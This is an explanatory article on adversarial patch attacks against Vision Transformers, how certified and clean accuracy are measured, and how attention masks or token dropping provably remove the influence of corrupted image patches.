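# Removing image patches from a Vision Transformer with attention masks, and what this does for robustness

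## Vision Transformers, adversarial patches and how robustness is measured

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts a picture into equal squares, turns each square into a vector, and mixes the vectors through self-attention, in which every vector draws on all the others. In an adversarial patch attack, someone fills one bounded region of the picture, for instance with a printed sticker, with pixels chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Because a ViT processes an image as separate squares, a defender can remove some of them from the computation with an attention mask, a matrix that stops the other vectors from drawing on them. If the removed squares contain everything the attacker changed, the attacker can't influence the prediction made from the remaining squares. How robust this makes a classifier depends on how the network passes information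 between vectors, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how robustness is defined.

### From pixels to a label

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They started from the Transformer, a network built for translating text, and changed as little of it as they could. In the name of their model ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the base size and 16 for the side of an image patch in pixels. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. An image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² image patches of side P, so here N = 224·224/16² = 196, in a 14 by 14 grid.

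Each image patch holds 16·16·3 = 768 numbers. The network strings them into one list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the token, a vector that also has 768 numbers. The two counts match by coincidence; the large version of the model uses vectors of 1,024. The tokens don't record where their patches came from, so the network adds to each a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. The model has to learn the layout of the grid in training, for example that place 15 lies directly below place 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained models, the embeddings of nearby places are similar. The network then adds to the front of the sequence a class token, a learned vector that corresponds to no image patch, which brings the total to 197 tokens.

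These pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. First, the tokens exchange information through self-attention. Then a small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately with the same weights. The layer normalises every token before each step, then adds the step's output to the token's value before normalisation, which carries its earlier content forward. After the last layer, a classification head computes one score per class from the class token alone, and the class with the highest score is the label. ImageNet, the benchmark behind most of the figures in this field, has 1,000 classes. The whole model has 86 million parameters.

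The attention step follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For every token the layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful to this token, the key encodes what sort of information the token has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. Stacked row by row, these vectors form Q, K and V. The calculation for token i then runs as follows:

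1. Take the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, and divide by √d, where d is the length of the query. This is the score sᵢⱼ. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax, aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). The weights are positive and add up to one.
3. Add up the values of all tokens, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is what token i receives.

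Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these calculations in parallel, called attention heads. Each head has its own matrices and uses d = 768/12 = 64. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and maps the result to 768 numbers.

Tokens exchange information only through attention, since the MLP, the normalisation and the classification head all work on single tokens. The softmax gives every finite score a weight above zero, so in every layer each token receives at least a little information from every other token. An attention mask prevents this for chosen pairs of tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

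### How far one layer reaches

Vaswani and colleagues point out that an attention layer connects all positions in one step. Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, spread information much more slowly. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs, often three by three. In a stack of L three-by-three layers, each output depends on a region 2L + 1 pixels wide, so covering the full width of a 224-pixel image would take more than a hundred layers. Practical networks need fewer because they shrink the image between layers, but each output of their early layers still depends on only a small region.

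The architecture of a Vision Transformer lets every layer attend across the whole image, but not every head does. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far each head attends by averaging pixel distances, weighted by attention, over 5,000 inputs. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others attended across the image, while in the highest layers every head was global. The larger models learned local heads when trained on some 300 million images, but not when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million alone.

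This reach helps an attacker, because a corrupted patch in the corner of the image can affect the class token in the first layer. Well-chosen pixels can also attract far more than their share of the attention weights.

### What the attacker may do

Most early research on fooling classifiers let the attacker alter every pixel of an image, but each only by a small amount ε, so that a person would see no difference. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead allowed a visible change but confined it to one spot. They optimised a single design over many photographs, at random positions, scales and rotations, so that it would work in new scenes, and printed it as a sticker. When they placed the sticker on a table beside a banana, a convolutional classifier's label changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

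An attack of this kind is also easier to carry out with physical objects, because a sticker or a patterned shirt avoids the problems that faint whole-image changes face outside the computer. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) lists these problems: noise in the surroundings destroys the changes, camera sensors miss them, printers reproduce them poorly, and nobody can repaint the entire background of a scene.

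Vision Transformers are still vulnerable to adversarial patches. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made adversarial patches with simulated fabric creases and tested them on four ViT-B/16 models that they had fine-tuned to tell pictures of people from pictures without people. Under attack, the models missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. However, the adversarial patches were 30 to 60% of the image size and were inserted digitally, so the result is only weak evidence of what a small sticker would do in front of a real camera.

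The formal threat model, which Huang and colleagues share with most work on provable defences, fits in one line:

x' = (1−p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x''

Here x is the original image and x' is the attacked one. The map p has the same height and width as the image, with ones inside a single square and zeros elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and x'' contains the pixel values the attacker chooses. The attacked image x' equals x outside the square, and inside it the attacker may set every pixel to any value. The square may lie anywhere, including on top of the object to be classified, and need not line up with the grid of image patches. A(x) is the set of all images the attacker can make from x in this way.

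Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, add two assumptions that are standard in this literature. The attacker knows the model and the defence in full, while the defender knows only an upper bound on the size of the square. A proof made for that bound does not cover larger squares. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a proof for squares also covers every other shape that fits inside one, because an attacker who controls a square may leave some of its pixels unchanged.

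The altered image x'' can also result from accidental damage. A smudge on the lens, a leaf across a road sign or an object unlike anything in the training data can change one region by any amount. Huang and colleagues emphasize that a guarantee against the worst adversarial patch therefore also covers natural damage of the same extent. With small whole-image changes, natural noise usually exceeds the limit ε and needs its own analysis. However, a network that copes with smudges may still fail against a designed pattern.

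Papers state the size of the square either in pixels or as a share of the image. At 224 by 224, which is 50,176 pixels:

| Side of the square | Pixels inside it | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | about 0.5% |
| 32 | 1,024 | about 2% |
| 112 | 12,544 | 25% |

The smallest of these has the area of one image patch of ViT-B/16. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses patch sizes of 1%, 2% and 3% on ImageNet, following the sizes common in earlier work, and 2% is the most common. Huang and colleagues use sizes up to 25%.

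### Why surviving known attacks counts for little

Testing a defence only against existing attacks can be badly misleading, as Chiang and colleagues showed with two published defences that clean up an image before classification. Local Gradient Smoothing damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside an adversarial patch. Digital Watermarking looks for dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive, and blanks them out. Against a standard attack with a 42-by-42-pixel square, accuracy was 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking.

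They then adapted the attack to each defence. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing step itself. Digital Watermarking contains an operation with no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as though that operation left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 14% and 13% respectively. The attacks could place their square only in the corners of the image. This makes the drop stronger evidence against the defences, because a real attacker has a much freer choice of position.

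A failed attack does not rule out a better one, so accuracy under the attacks tried so far is only an upper bound on a defence's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Testing every possible patch is infeasible. A 32×32 square has 193² = 37,249 possible positions in a 224×224 image, which a computer could work through, but with 256 levels per colour value, each position allows 256^3,072 different contents. A proof has to cover all those contents without checking each one. The most direct way is to show that some prediction does not depend on the region at all.

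### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Work on provable defences reports two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the system classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that it also classifies every image in A(x) correctly. Chiang and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a lower bound on robustness, because a proof can fail even for an image that no attacker could make the system misclassify. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy if both count the same answers as correct, because a certified image must also be classified correctly.

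For a certified image x with correct label y and the defended system g, the proof can provide either of two guarantees.

- Certified recovery: for every x' in A(x), g(x') = y. The system returns the original label whatever the attacker does.
- Certified detection: for every x' in A(x), either g(x') = y or g raises an alarm. The attacker cannot get a wrong label past the system unnoticed, but may well get an alarm.

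An invented example shows how the numbers can differ. A detection system and a recovery system receive the same ten labelled photographs, and both return the same labels on the unattacked images.

| Photographs | Label without attack | Detection proof | Recovery proof | Best attack tried on the recovery system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 5–6 | right | succeeds | does not succeed | fails |
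| 7–8 | right | does not succeed | does not succeed | changes the label |
| 9–10 | wrong | none | none | label already wrong |

Clean accuracy is 80% for both systems. Certified accuracy is 60% for detection and 40% for recovery. The recovery system still labels six photographs correctly under the strongest attack tried so far, so its true accuracy against the best possible attacker is between 40% and 60%. The uncertainty comes from photographs 5 and 6, which no attack has caused the system to mislabel, though nobody has proved that none could.

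An attacker might trigger the alarm on all six of the photographs behind the 60% detection figure, leaving the user with no labels for them. Detection figures are usually higher than recovery figures because an alarm counts as a success, so comparing the two as if they measured the same thing is a mistake.

Suppose the detection system also raises an alarm on photographs 7 and 8 when nobody has altered them. Huang and colleagues would still report a clean accuracy of 80%, because they count correct labels and ignore alarms. If false alarms counted as errors, the figure would drop to 60%. Huang and colleagues note that earlier work on certified detection defines clean accuracy differently.

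Calculating either percentage also requires the correct labels. Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled test images, and treat the result as an estimate of how the system will perform in use, not a guarantee for any single new image. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) regard this as a gap, because a deployed system may receive images that already contain an adversarial patch, and a certificate for the clean original does not automatically apply to the attacked version.

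Whether a detection or a recovery guarantee is more useful depends on what happens after an alarm. *PatchGuard++* (2021) considers a car that detects an attack and hands control back to the driver. Xiang and colleagues reply, in effect, that a fully autonomous car has no driver to take over, and that an attacker who can force an alarm at will has already disabled the system. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also treats frequent reliance on a fallback as the main drawback of detection. Recovery avoids this problem but is harder to prove, because the system must work out which of several conflicting predictions the attacker did not affect.

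## What a corrupted region does to self-attention

In an unmasked ViT, an attacker who controls a single 16×16 square, half a percent of the image, can often change the predicted label. Self-attention computes its attention weights from the image, so controlling part of the image gives the attacker some control over those weights. A corrupted token can take a large share of the attention in one layer and pass its content to the other tokens, and later layers spread it further.

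### How one token crowds out the rest

Let k be the corrupted token. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(sᵢₖ) gives the weight that any token i assigns to it:

aᵢₖ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ))

Attention weights depend only on the exponentials of the differences between scores. If the other 196 tokens of ViT-B/16 all have the same score and k's score is higher by Δ, k's attention weight is e^Δ / (e^Δ + 196).

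| Lead Δ of the corrupted token | Its weight | Left for the other 196 tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 43% | 57% |
| 8 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

Token i receives aᵢₖvₖ plus the weighted values of the other tokens. With a lead of 8, almost everything it receives is vₖ, which the network computed from the attacker's pixels. The layer adds this to token i's earlier content, and the next layer computes token i's query, key and value from the result. The attacker's pixels therefore continue to affect token i even if no later layer attends to token k.

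To do this across the image, k's key has to match many queries at once, which is easy if the queries are similar. Each query is the sum of a shared average and an individual remainder, qᵢ = q̄ + rᵢ. The score of k with query i is then (q̄·kₖ + rᵢ·kₖ)/√d, and the first term is the same for every i. A key that points along q̄ therefore raises k's score with all the queries.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied when this happens. They drew artificial tokens at random and let a simulated attacker alter one of them. The attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token 99% or more of their attention. The attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. In the last case, the queries form one cluster and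 the keys another, so a single key moved towards the queries outscores all the other keys.

Trained ViTs largely meet these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the matrix that turns pairs of tokens into scores. This value is the most the matrix can magnify a change in one token. In the first layer, it was 0.80 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently. In the sixth layer, it was only 4.8 in the trained ViT-B and 29 in DeiT-B.

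### Natural damage and designed patterns

Corruption alone does not make a token dominate the attention. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared natural damage with adversarial patches on two pairs of models. Each pair had a DeiT, which is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation, and a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, trained with exactly the DeiT settings. In the larger pair, DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 79.85%, and ResNet50 has 25 million and 78.79%. In the smaller pair, DeiT-tiny reached 72.18% and ResNet18 reached 69.39%.

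The test of natural damage used 10,000 images that both models of a pair classified correctly. It applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen image patches at the highest severity. In the attack, an optimiser with full access to the model chose every pixel of one to four patches. The fooling rate is the share of these images that the model then got wrong.

| Fooling rate (%) | 32 patches damaged | 96 damaged | All 196 damaged | 1 patch attacked | 2 attacked | 4 attacked |
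|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

The DeiTs withstood natural damage better than the ResNets but were much more vulnerable to attacks. Natural damage to 32 image patches, a sixth of the picture, changed DeiT-small's answer on 1.8% of images, while an attack on one image patch changed it on 61.5%. DeiT-small was also more vulnerable than ResNet50 when the attacker had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, with attacks succeeding on 24.9% of images compared with 7.4%.

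Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their visualisations, DeiT gave less attention to naturally damaged image patches that covered the main object, whereas ResNet treated them much like intact ones. DeiT's attention shifted towards adversarial patches. The visualisations cover only selected images, but Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly the score of the correct class depended on the pixels of the attacked square. In ResNet50, the square accounted for 0.42% of the total sensitivity, slightly less than its 0.5% share of the area. In DeiT-small, it accounted for 1.98%, about four times its share. The researchers observe that most of DeiT's attention still stayed on the object, so an attack can evidently succeed by drawing only part of the attention.

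Other architectures provide firmer evidence that attention is responsible. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of patches but mixes them with weights fixed after training, so an attacker can't raise the weight of a token. Its fooling rate was 31.36%, close to ResNet50's. The Swin Transformer uses attention only within small windows of neighbouring patches, and it was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

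### Smoothed Attention

If the damage comes from one score towering over the others, shrinking the gaps between scores should help. Gu and colleagues did this with a temperature T greater than 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/T)

Every gap is now T times smaller. In the example above, T = 2 cuts the corrupted token's lead from 8 to 4 and its weight from 94% to 22%. They report that this Smoothed Attention made ViTs more robust at every temperature tested and rarely reduced clean accuracy. On Swin the gain was tiny, as one would expect if its windows already prevent capture.

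However, Smoothed Attention only weakens the attacker's influence. No finite temperature reduces a weight to zero, and even equal weights would leave the corrupted token with its 0.5% share in every layer. An attacker can also look for pixels that produce a larger lead. Because the method doesn't rule out a better attack, the result is more useful as support for the explanation than as a defence.

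### Attacks designed for attention

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that the standard attacks of the time, which had been developed on convolutional networks, made ViTs look more robust than they are. These attacks follow gradients, which estimate how small changes to the pixels would affect the output. When the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens, small changes barely affect the attention weights. In the ViTs they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the attacks mostly changed what the corrupted token passes on and did little to change how much attention it gets.

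They tested ordinary attacks and attacks aimed at the attention scores. Both used a 16×16 adversarial patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack aimed at attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | does not apply |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
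| ViT-B/16, 384×384 input | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 input | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

In the 384×384 models, the adversarial patch covers only 0.17% of the image. The ordinary attack, run here with an improved optimiser, causes most of the accuracy loss in every row. Targeting attention as well made a large relative difference for ViT-B/16, but it lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by less than four more points. A corrupted token can thus cause a wrong label either by capturing attention or through the content it passes on, and that content can do much of the harm by itself.

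Targeting attention made a far bigger difference in DETR, an object detector that feeds a convolutional network's output into a Transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64-pixel adversarial patch near the top left corner of each of 100 photographs, covering less than 0.64% of the image. For one version of DETR, mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under the ordinary attack and to 2.1 under the attack on attention. They excluded detections that lay mostly under the patch, so the missing objects were elsewhere in the image.

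Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, also attacked single image patches, on 2,500 ImageNet images, and let the attacker pick the most influential image patch for each model. With one image patch attacked, robust accuracy was 6.25% for DeiT-small and 24.00% for ResNet50. With two, it was 0.20% and 6.65%. The largest pair had nearly equal accuracy, at 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet-152, but adding a term that targeted attention lowered DeiT-B to 18.95%.

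The ranking reversed when Fu and colleagues tightly restricted the attacker. When each colour value in the chosen image patch could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, DeiT-small kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet50 kept 51.16%. At 128 steps, DeiT-small kept 14.50% and ResNet50 24.64%. When the attacker could change only about 25 of the 256 pixels in one image patch, DeiT-small did better by 12 points, but at about 150 pixels it did worse by 4. An adversarial patch in the usual threat model has neither limit, so it falls in the range where DeiT-small did worse.

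### Noise in place of content

*Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) seems to contradict the finding that natural damage has little effect on ViTs. The researchers replaced a random 10% of the image patches with noise. The accuracy of RVT-Ti, a small ViT designed for robustness, then ranged from about 60% to 75% depending on which patches they replaced, compared with 79.2% on intact images. The noise also changed attention. For one example image, the cosine similarity between the attention maps with and without noise averaged only 0.43, where 1 would mean no change in pattern, and the researchers found similar shifts throughout ImageNet.

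Gu and colleagues corrupted image patches but left much of their content recognisable, while Guo and colleagues replaced the content with noise. When Guo and colleagues instead added the strongest noise on top of the original pixels in their example image, the model's confidence in the correct class fell by only 2.5 percentage points from 63.8%. Replacing the pixels with noise cut it to below 20%, and an adversarial change to the same image patches cut it to 3.1%. They note that the small drop from added noise agrees with Gu and colleagues' results, and suggest that a noisy image patch still contains enough information for the network to relate it to its neighbours.

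A low similarity between attention maps also doesn't prove that the noise drew the attention, because the similarity falls just as much if attention moves away from the noise. Gu and colleagues saw attention move away like this when natural damage covered the object. But the noise does reduce accuracy, and missing content explains only part of the loss, since Guo and colleagues found noise harder for the model than dropping the image patches. They then trained models to produce similar internal features with and without the noise. This raised the attention similarity for the example image to 0.91, though it lowered RVT-Ti's error score on a standard benchmark of corrupted images only from 57.0 to 55.7.

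### Training, position and the patch grid

The gap between ViTs and convolutional networks partly reflects their training. Gu and colleagues tested a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The fooling rate was 51.3% with a technique that rescales the network's weights, and 71.1% when they added a second technique that normalises groups of features. Clean accuracy was nearly the same. This 20-point difference within one architecture is about two-thirds of the 31-point gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50. Lovisotto and colleagues' results for ViT-B and DeiT-B also differ widely, although the two models share an architecture.

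For this reason, the matched pairs of Gu and colleagues are the best evidence on the effect of architecture. Fu and colleagues used official pretrained models, whose training recipes differ. This may explain why the two studies disagree about changes limited to 8 steps. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-small more robust, while Gu and colleagues found it slightly less robust than ResNet50, with a fooling rate of 4.1% against 2.9%. The studies also chose positions and counted errors differently, which could also explain the disagreement. The advantage of ViTs against weak changes is therefore less certain than their disadvantage against unrestricted ones.

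The position of the corrupted patch also matters. Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate at each of the 196 positions in the patch grid. ResNet18's rate was 17 to 22% in the four corners and rose to 60% near the centre, and this pattern remained when the main object was in a corner of the picture. DeiT-tiny's rates were fairly even, with 69% in two of the corners. The corner placement in Lovisotto and colleagues' test therefore favoured the ResNet, and they note that a central position could hurt a convolutional network more.

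Another objection is that these attacks fill one image patch exactly, which gives the attacker complete control of its token, while a real sticker will usually straddle several. When Gu and colleagues put the 16×16 square at random positions and optimised it there, DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than ResNet's. Adversarial patches were far less effective when moved after optimisation. Moving one by a single pixel reduced the fooling rate to 0.27% on DeiT-small and 2.54% on DeiT-tiny. When it was moved by 16 pixels, so that it filled the neighbouring image patch exactly, the rates were 8.43% and 29.15%.

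The objection is weaker for larger squares. Any square at least 31 pixels wide contains at least one complete 16×16 image patch wherever it lies, so the common 32-pixel attack always fully controls at least one token. An attacker can also make a pattern that works in more than one position by varying the position during optimisation.

### Recent tests and realistic adversarial patches

Adversarial patches transfer poorly between models, so a ViT can look robust when tested with patches made for other networks. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) applied ten existing patches to 5,000 ImageNet images. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 85.10% to 82.68%, while ResNet-50's fell from 82.70% to 60.85%. But the patches' designers had optimised them against three older convolutional networks, not a ViT, so the test shows what happens when an attacker lacks access to the model. Among the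 four models of Gu and colleagues, a 16×16 adversarial patch made for one model never fooled another more than 2.2% of the time. A low transfer rate gives little protection under the standard threat model, in which the attacker knows the network.

Kumar and Agarwal also added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. With both the noise and an adversarial patch, accuracy was 62.84% for ViT-B/16 and 12.49% for ResNet-50. The comparison has no figures for noise alone, so it doesn't show how much of the extra loss comes from the combination. The results suggest that tests on clean photographs understate the errors these models would make on images from a noisy camera.

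The creased adversarial patches of Cools and colleagues (2025) are closer to a deliberate attack on a ViT. They adapted a method built for convolutional detectors and optimised patterns for each target model, using random rotation, scaling, shear, lighting changes and noise to imitate what happens to a pattern printed on clothing. The success rate depended heavily on pretraining. The attack worked least often on a model pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, and almost every time on DINO, which was pretrained without labels. It succeeded 65.17% of the time on DINOv3, a later model in the DINO family.

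Cools and colleagues take the result for the ImageNet-21k model as a sign that more pretraining data helps, but four models that differ in several respects are weak evidence for that. They also left a comparison with random patterns of the same size to future work. The patterns were so large that the models may have missed some people only because the pattern hid them, not because it disrupted attention.

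They also left tests with printed patterns to future work. According to *AdvScene* (2026), a printed adversarial patch has to withstand the effects of the printer and camera, sensor noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. Simulating such changes during design makes the pattern more robust, but *AdvScene* stresses that evaluation still requires testing one fixed pattern under controlled changes of view. The sensitivity to single-pixel shifts is another reason not to infer a printed patch's success rate from the digital results.

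## How an attention mask removes image patches

An attention mask cuts corrupted tokens off completely, unlike Smoothed Attention. If it does so in every layer, the pixels behind the masked tokens have no effect on the output. The technique comes from language models such as GPT-3, which use a mask to keep each word from drawing on the words after it. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) note the resemblance in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, where they use masks to hide image patches from a ViT and measure how much each patch contributes to a prediction. Other researchers remove tokens to make networks faster. In both of these uses, it does little harm if the removed tokens still slightly affect the output, but a defence has to prevent this because an attacker would try to exploit it.

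### The masked formula

Let S be the set of tokens to remove. Masked attention adds a matrix M to the scores before the softmax:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if token j is in S, and 0 otherwise

Row i of the score matrix contains the scores that token i assigns to all tokens, and column j contains the scores that all tokens assign to token j. The mask therefore fills whole columns with −∞. In ViT-B/16, M has 197 rows and 197 columns, and removing nine image patches fills nine of the columns. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the attention weights become

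aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ∉S exp(sᵢₖ) for j outside S, and aᵢⱼ = 0 for j in S.

The masked tokens disappear from both the sum in the denominator and the weighted sum of values, so the remaining weights still add up to one. *Cloak* (2026) uses this formula, with the same mask in every self-attention layer, to hide a robot's gripper from the network that controls the robot.

The mask doesn't block the rows of the masked tokens, so these tokens can still attend to visible ones. This doesn't affect the visible tokens, because they can't attend to masked ones. If those rows were masked too, all their scores would be minus infinity, and the softmax would divide zero by zero. In *DynamicViT: Efficient Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021) also let every token attend to itself, for numerical stability. They point out that this doesn't change the result,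 because a removed token then contributes only to itself.

### Why the masked pixels cannot affect the output

Suppose two images x and x' are identical outside a region R. Let S contain the token of every image patch that R touches, even by one pixel. The class token is never in S. With the tokens in S masked, the network gives the same output for x and x', a property called non-interference. The proof shows layer by layer that every visible token, meaning every token outside S, has the same value for both images.

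1. **Input.** A visible image patch contains no pixel of R, so its pixels are the same in x and x'. The embedding matrix and the position embeddings don't depend on the image, so the resulting token is the same too. The class token also starts out the same for every image.
2. **Normalisation.** Suppose the visible tokens are the same for both images when they enter a layer. Layer normalisation rescales each token using only that token's own numbers, so the visible tokens remain the same, and so do their queries, keys and values.
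3. **Attention.** A visible token i receives Σⱼ∉S aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights in this sum depend only on the queries and keys of visible tokens, so the sum is the same for both images.
4. **Rest of the layer.** The layer adds the sum to token i's earlier content, normalises the result and applies the MLP. All of this happens to one token at a time. The visible tokens therefore leave the layer unchanged between x and x', and steps 2 to 4 apply again to the next layer.
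5. **Output.** After the last layer the class token is the same for both images. The classification head uses nothing else, so all the class scores are the same, not just the label.

The masked tokens may differ between the two images, but no visible token attends to them. The proof doesn't depend on how large the change is, how the attacker found it or how the network was trained, and it holds even for a network with random weights. It therefore doesn't show that the label is correct, and a network that receives too little of the image may give the same wrong label for both images.

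PatchCensor's guarantee depends on this property, which Huang and colleagues write as fⱼ(x') = fⱼ(x), where fⱼ is the prediction whose mask covers the adversarial patch. They infer it directly from the mask excluding the patch, and the steps above show why that inference is correct for a standard ViT.

The proof also assumes that S is the same for x and x'. This holds if the defender fixes the masks in advance, but it can fail if a network selects them based on the image. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a model whose first stage processes the whole image and selects regions, and whose second stage can use only those regions. An attacker who changes only pixels outside the selected regions can't affect the second stage directly, but might still affect which regions the first stage selects.

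### A worked example with four tokens

An invented example shows why the mask has to act before the softmax. In it, a small network has a class token and three image patches, A, B and C, and an attacker controls C. The example covers what the class token receives in one attention head, and each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| | Class token | A | B | C, clean | C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
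| Score s | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 3.18 |
| exp(s) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Value v | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −14 |

The three tokens that the attacker doesn't control contribute 2·10 + 1·2 + 1·6 = 28 to the weighted sum and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 to the denominator.

| Method | Result, clean image | Result, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | (28 + 4·5) / 8 = 6 | (28 − 24·14) / 28 = −11 |
| Score of C set to −∞ before the softmax | 28 / 4 = 7 | 28 / 4 = 7 |
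| Weight of C set to 0 after the softmax | 28 / 8 = 3.5 | 28 / 28 = 1 |

Without a mask, C gets 24/28 = 86% of the weight and changes the result from 6 to −11. With the correct mask, the result is 7 in both cases. This differs from the unmasked result of 6 because the mask also removes C's contribution to the clean image.

Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes C's value, but C's key still affects the result. The softmax divides by a sum that includes exp(s), where s is C's score, so the result is 28/(4 + exp(s)). By raising or lowering s, the attacker can move the result anywhere between 0 and 7. The next normalisation doesn't undo this, because the layer first adds the result to the token's earlier content, and a smaller result makes up a smaller share of that sum. The attacker can do this to every visible token, and to a different extent in each head.

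In exact arithmetic, dividing the remaining weights by their sum corrects the error. In the attacked image, the weights 2/28, 1/28 and 1/28 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as with the correct mask. On a computer, if C's score is far enough above the others, their weights can round to zero before the division, which then fails. Masking the scores instead of the weights avoids this problem.

Written descriptions often don't specify which procedure a program uses. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024), which studies why a driving model chooses an action, describes an attention mask that sets the weights of masked tokens to 0. That description fits both the correct mask, which rescales the other weights, and the faulty one, which doesn't, so someone has to check the code to support a security claim.

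Rao and colleagues found that a token replaced with a vector of zeros still influences the others through the softmax. *Infor-Coef* (2023), on speeding up language models, gives the same reason for using an attention mask instead. In the example, a zeroed C has a score and a value of 0 if the layer has no bias terms. The result is then 28/5 = 5.6 for both images, because the zeros contain nothing from the attacker's pixels. Zeroing tokens before the first layer therefore distorts the prediction but doesn't let the attacker influence it.

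### Dropping the tokens instead

Token dropping deletes the tokens in S from the sequence before the first layer. The softmax then runs over only the remaining tokens, which gives exactly the masked weights above. Normalisation and the MLP process each token separately, so the length of the sequence does not affect them. By the same layer-by-layer argument, the visible tokens have the same values whether the defender masks or drops the tokens in S. *Cloak* states this equivalence, as do Rao and colleagues.

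Dropping tokens requires each remaining token to keep its original position embedding. If the network deleted token 15 and renumbered the rest, the image patch from position 16 would get the embedding for position 15, and every later patch would also appear to have moved. An attacker's deleted patch still couldn't affect the prediction, but the layout of the image would be wrong. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, avoid this by adding position embeddings to all tokens before dropping the hidden ones. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025), in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, use token dropping on a ViT-B/16 to find which parts of a colonoscopy image lead it to report a polyp. They repeatedly remove the most influential token until the prediction changes, always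 keeping the class token.

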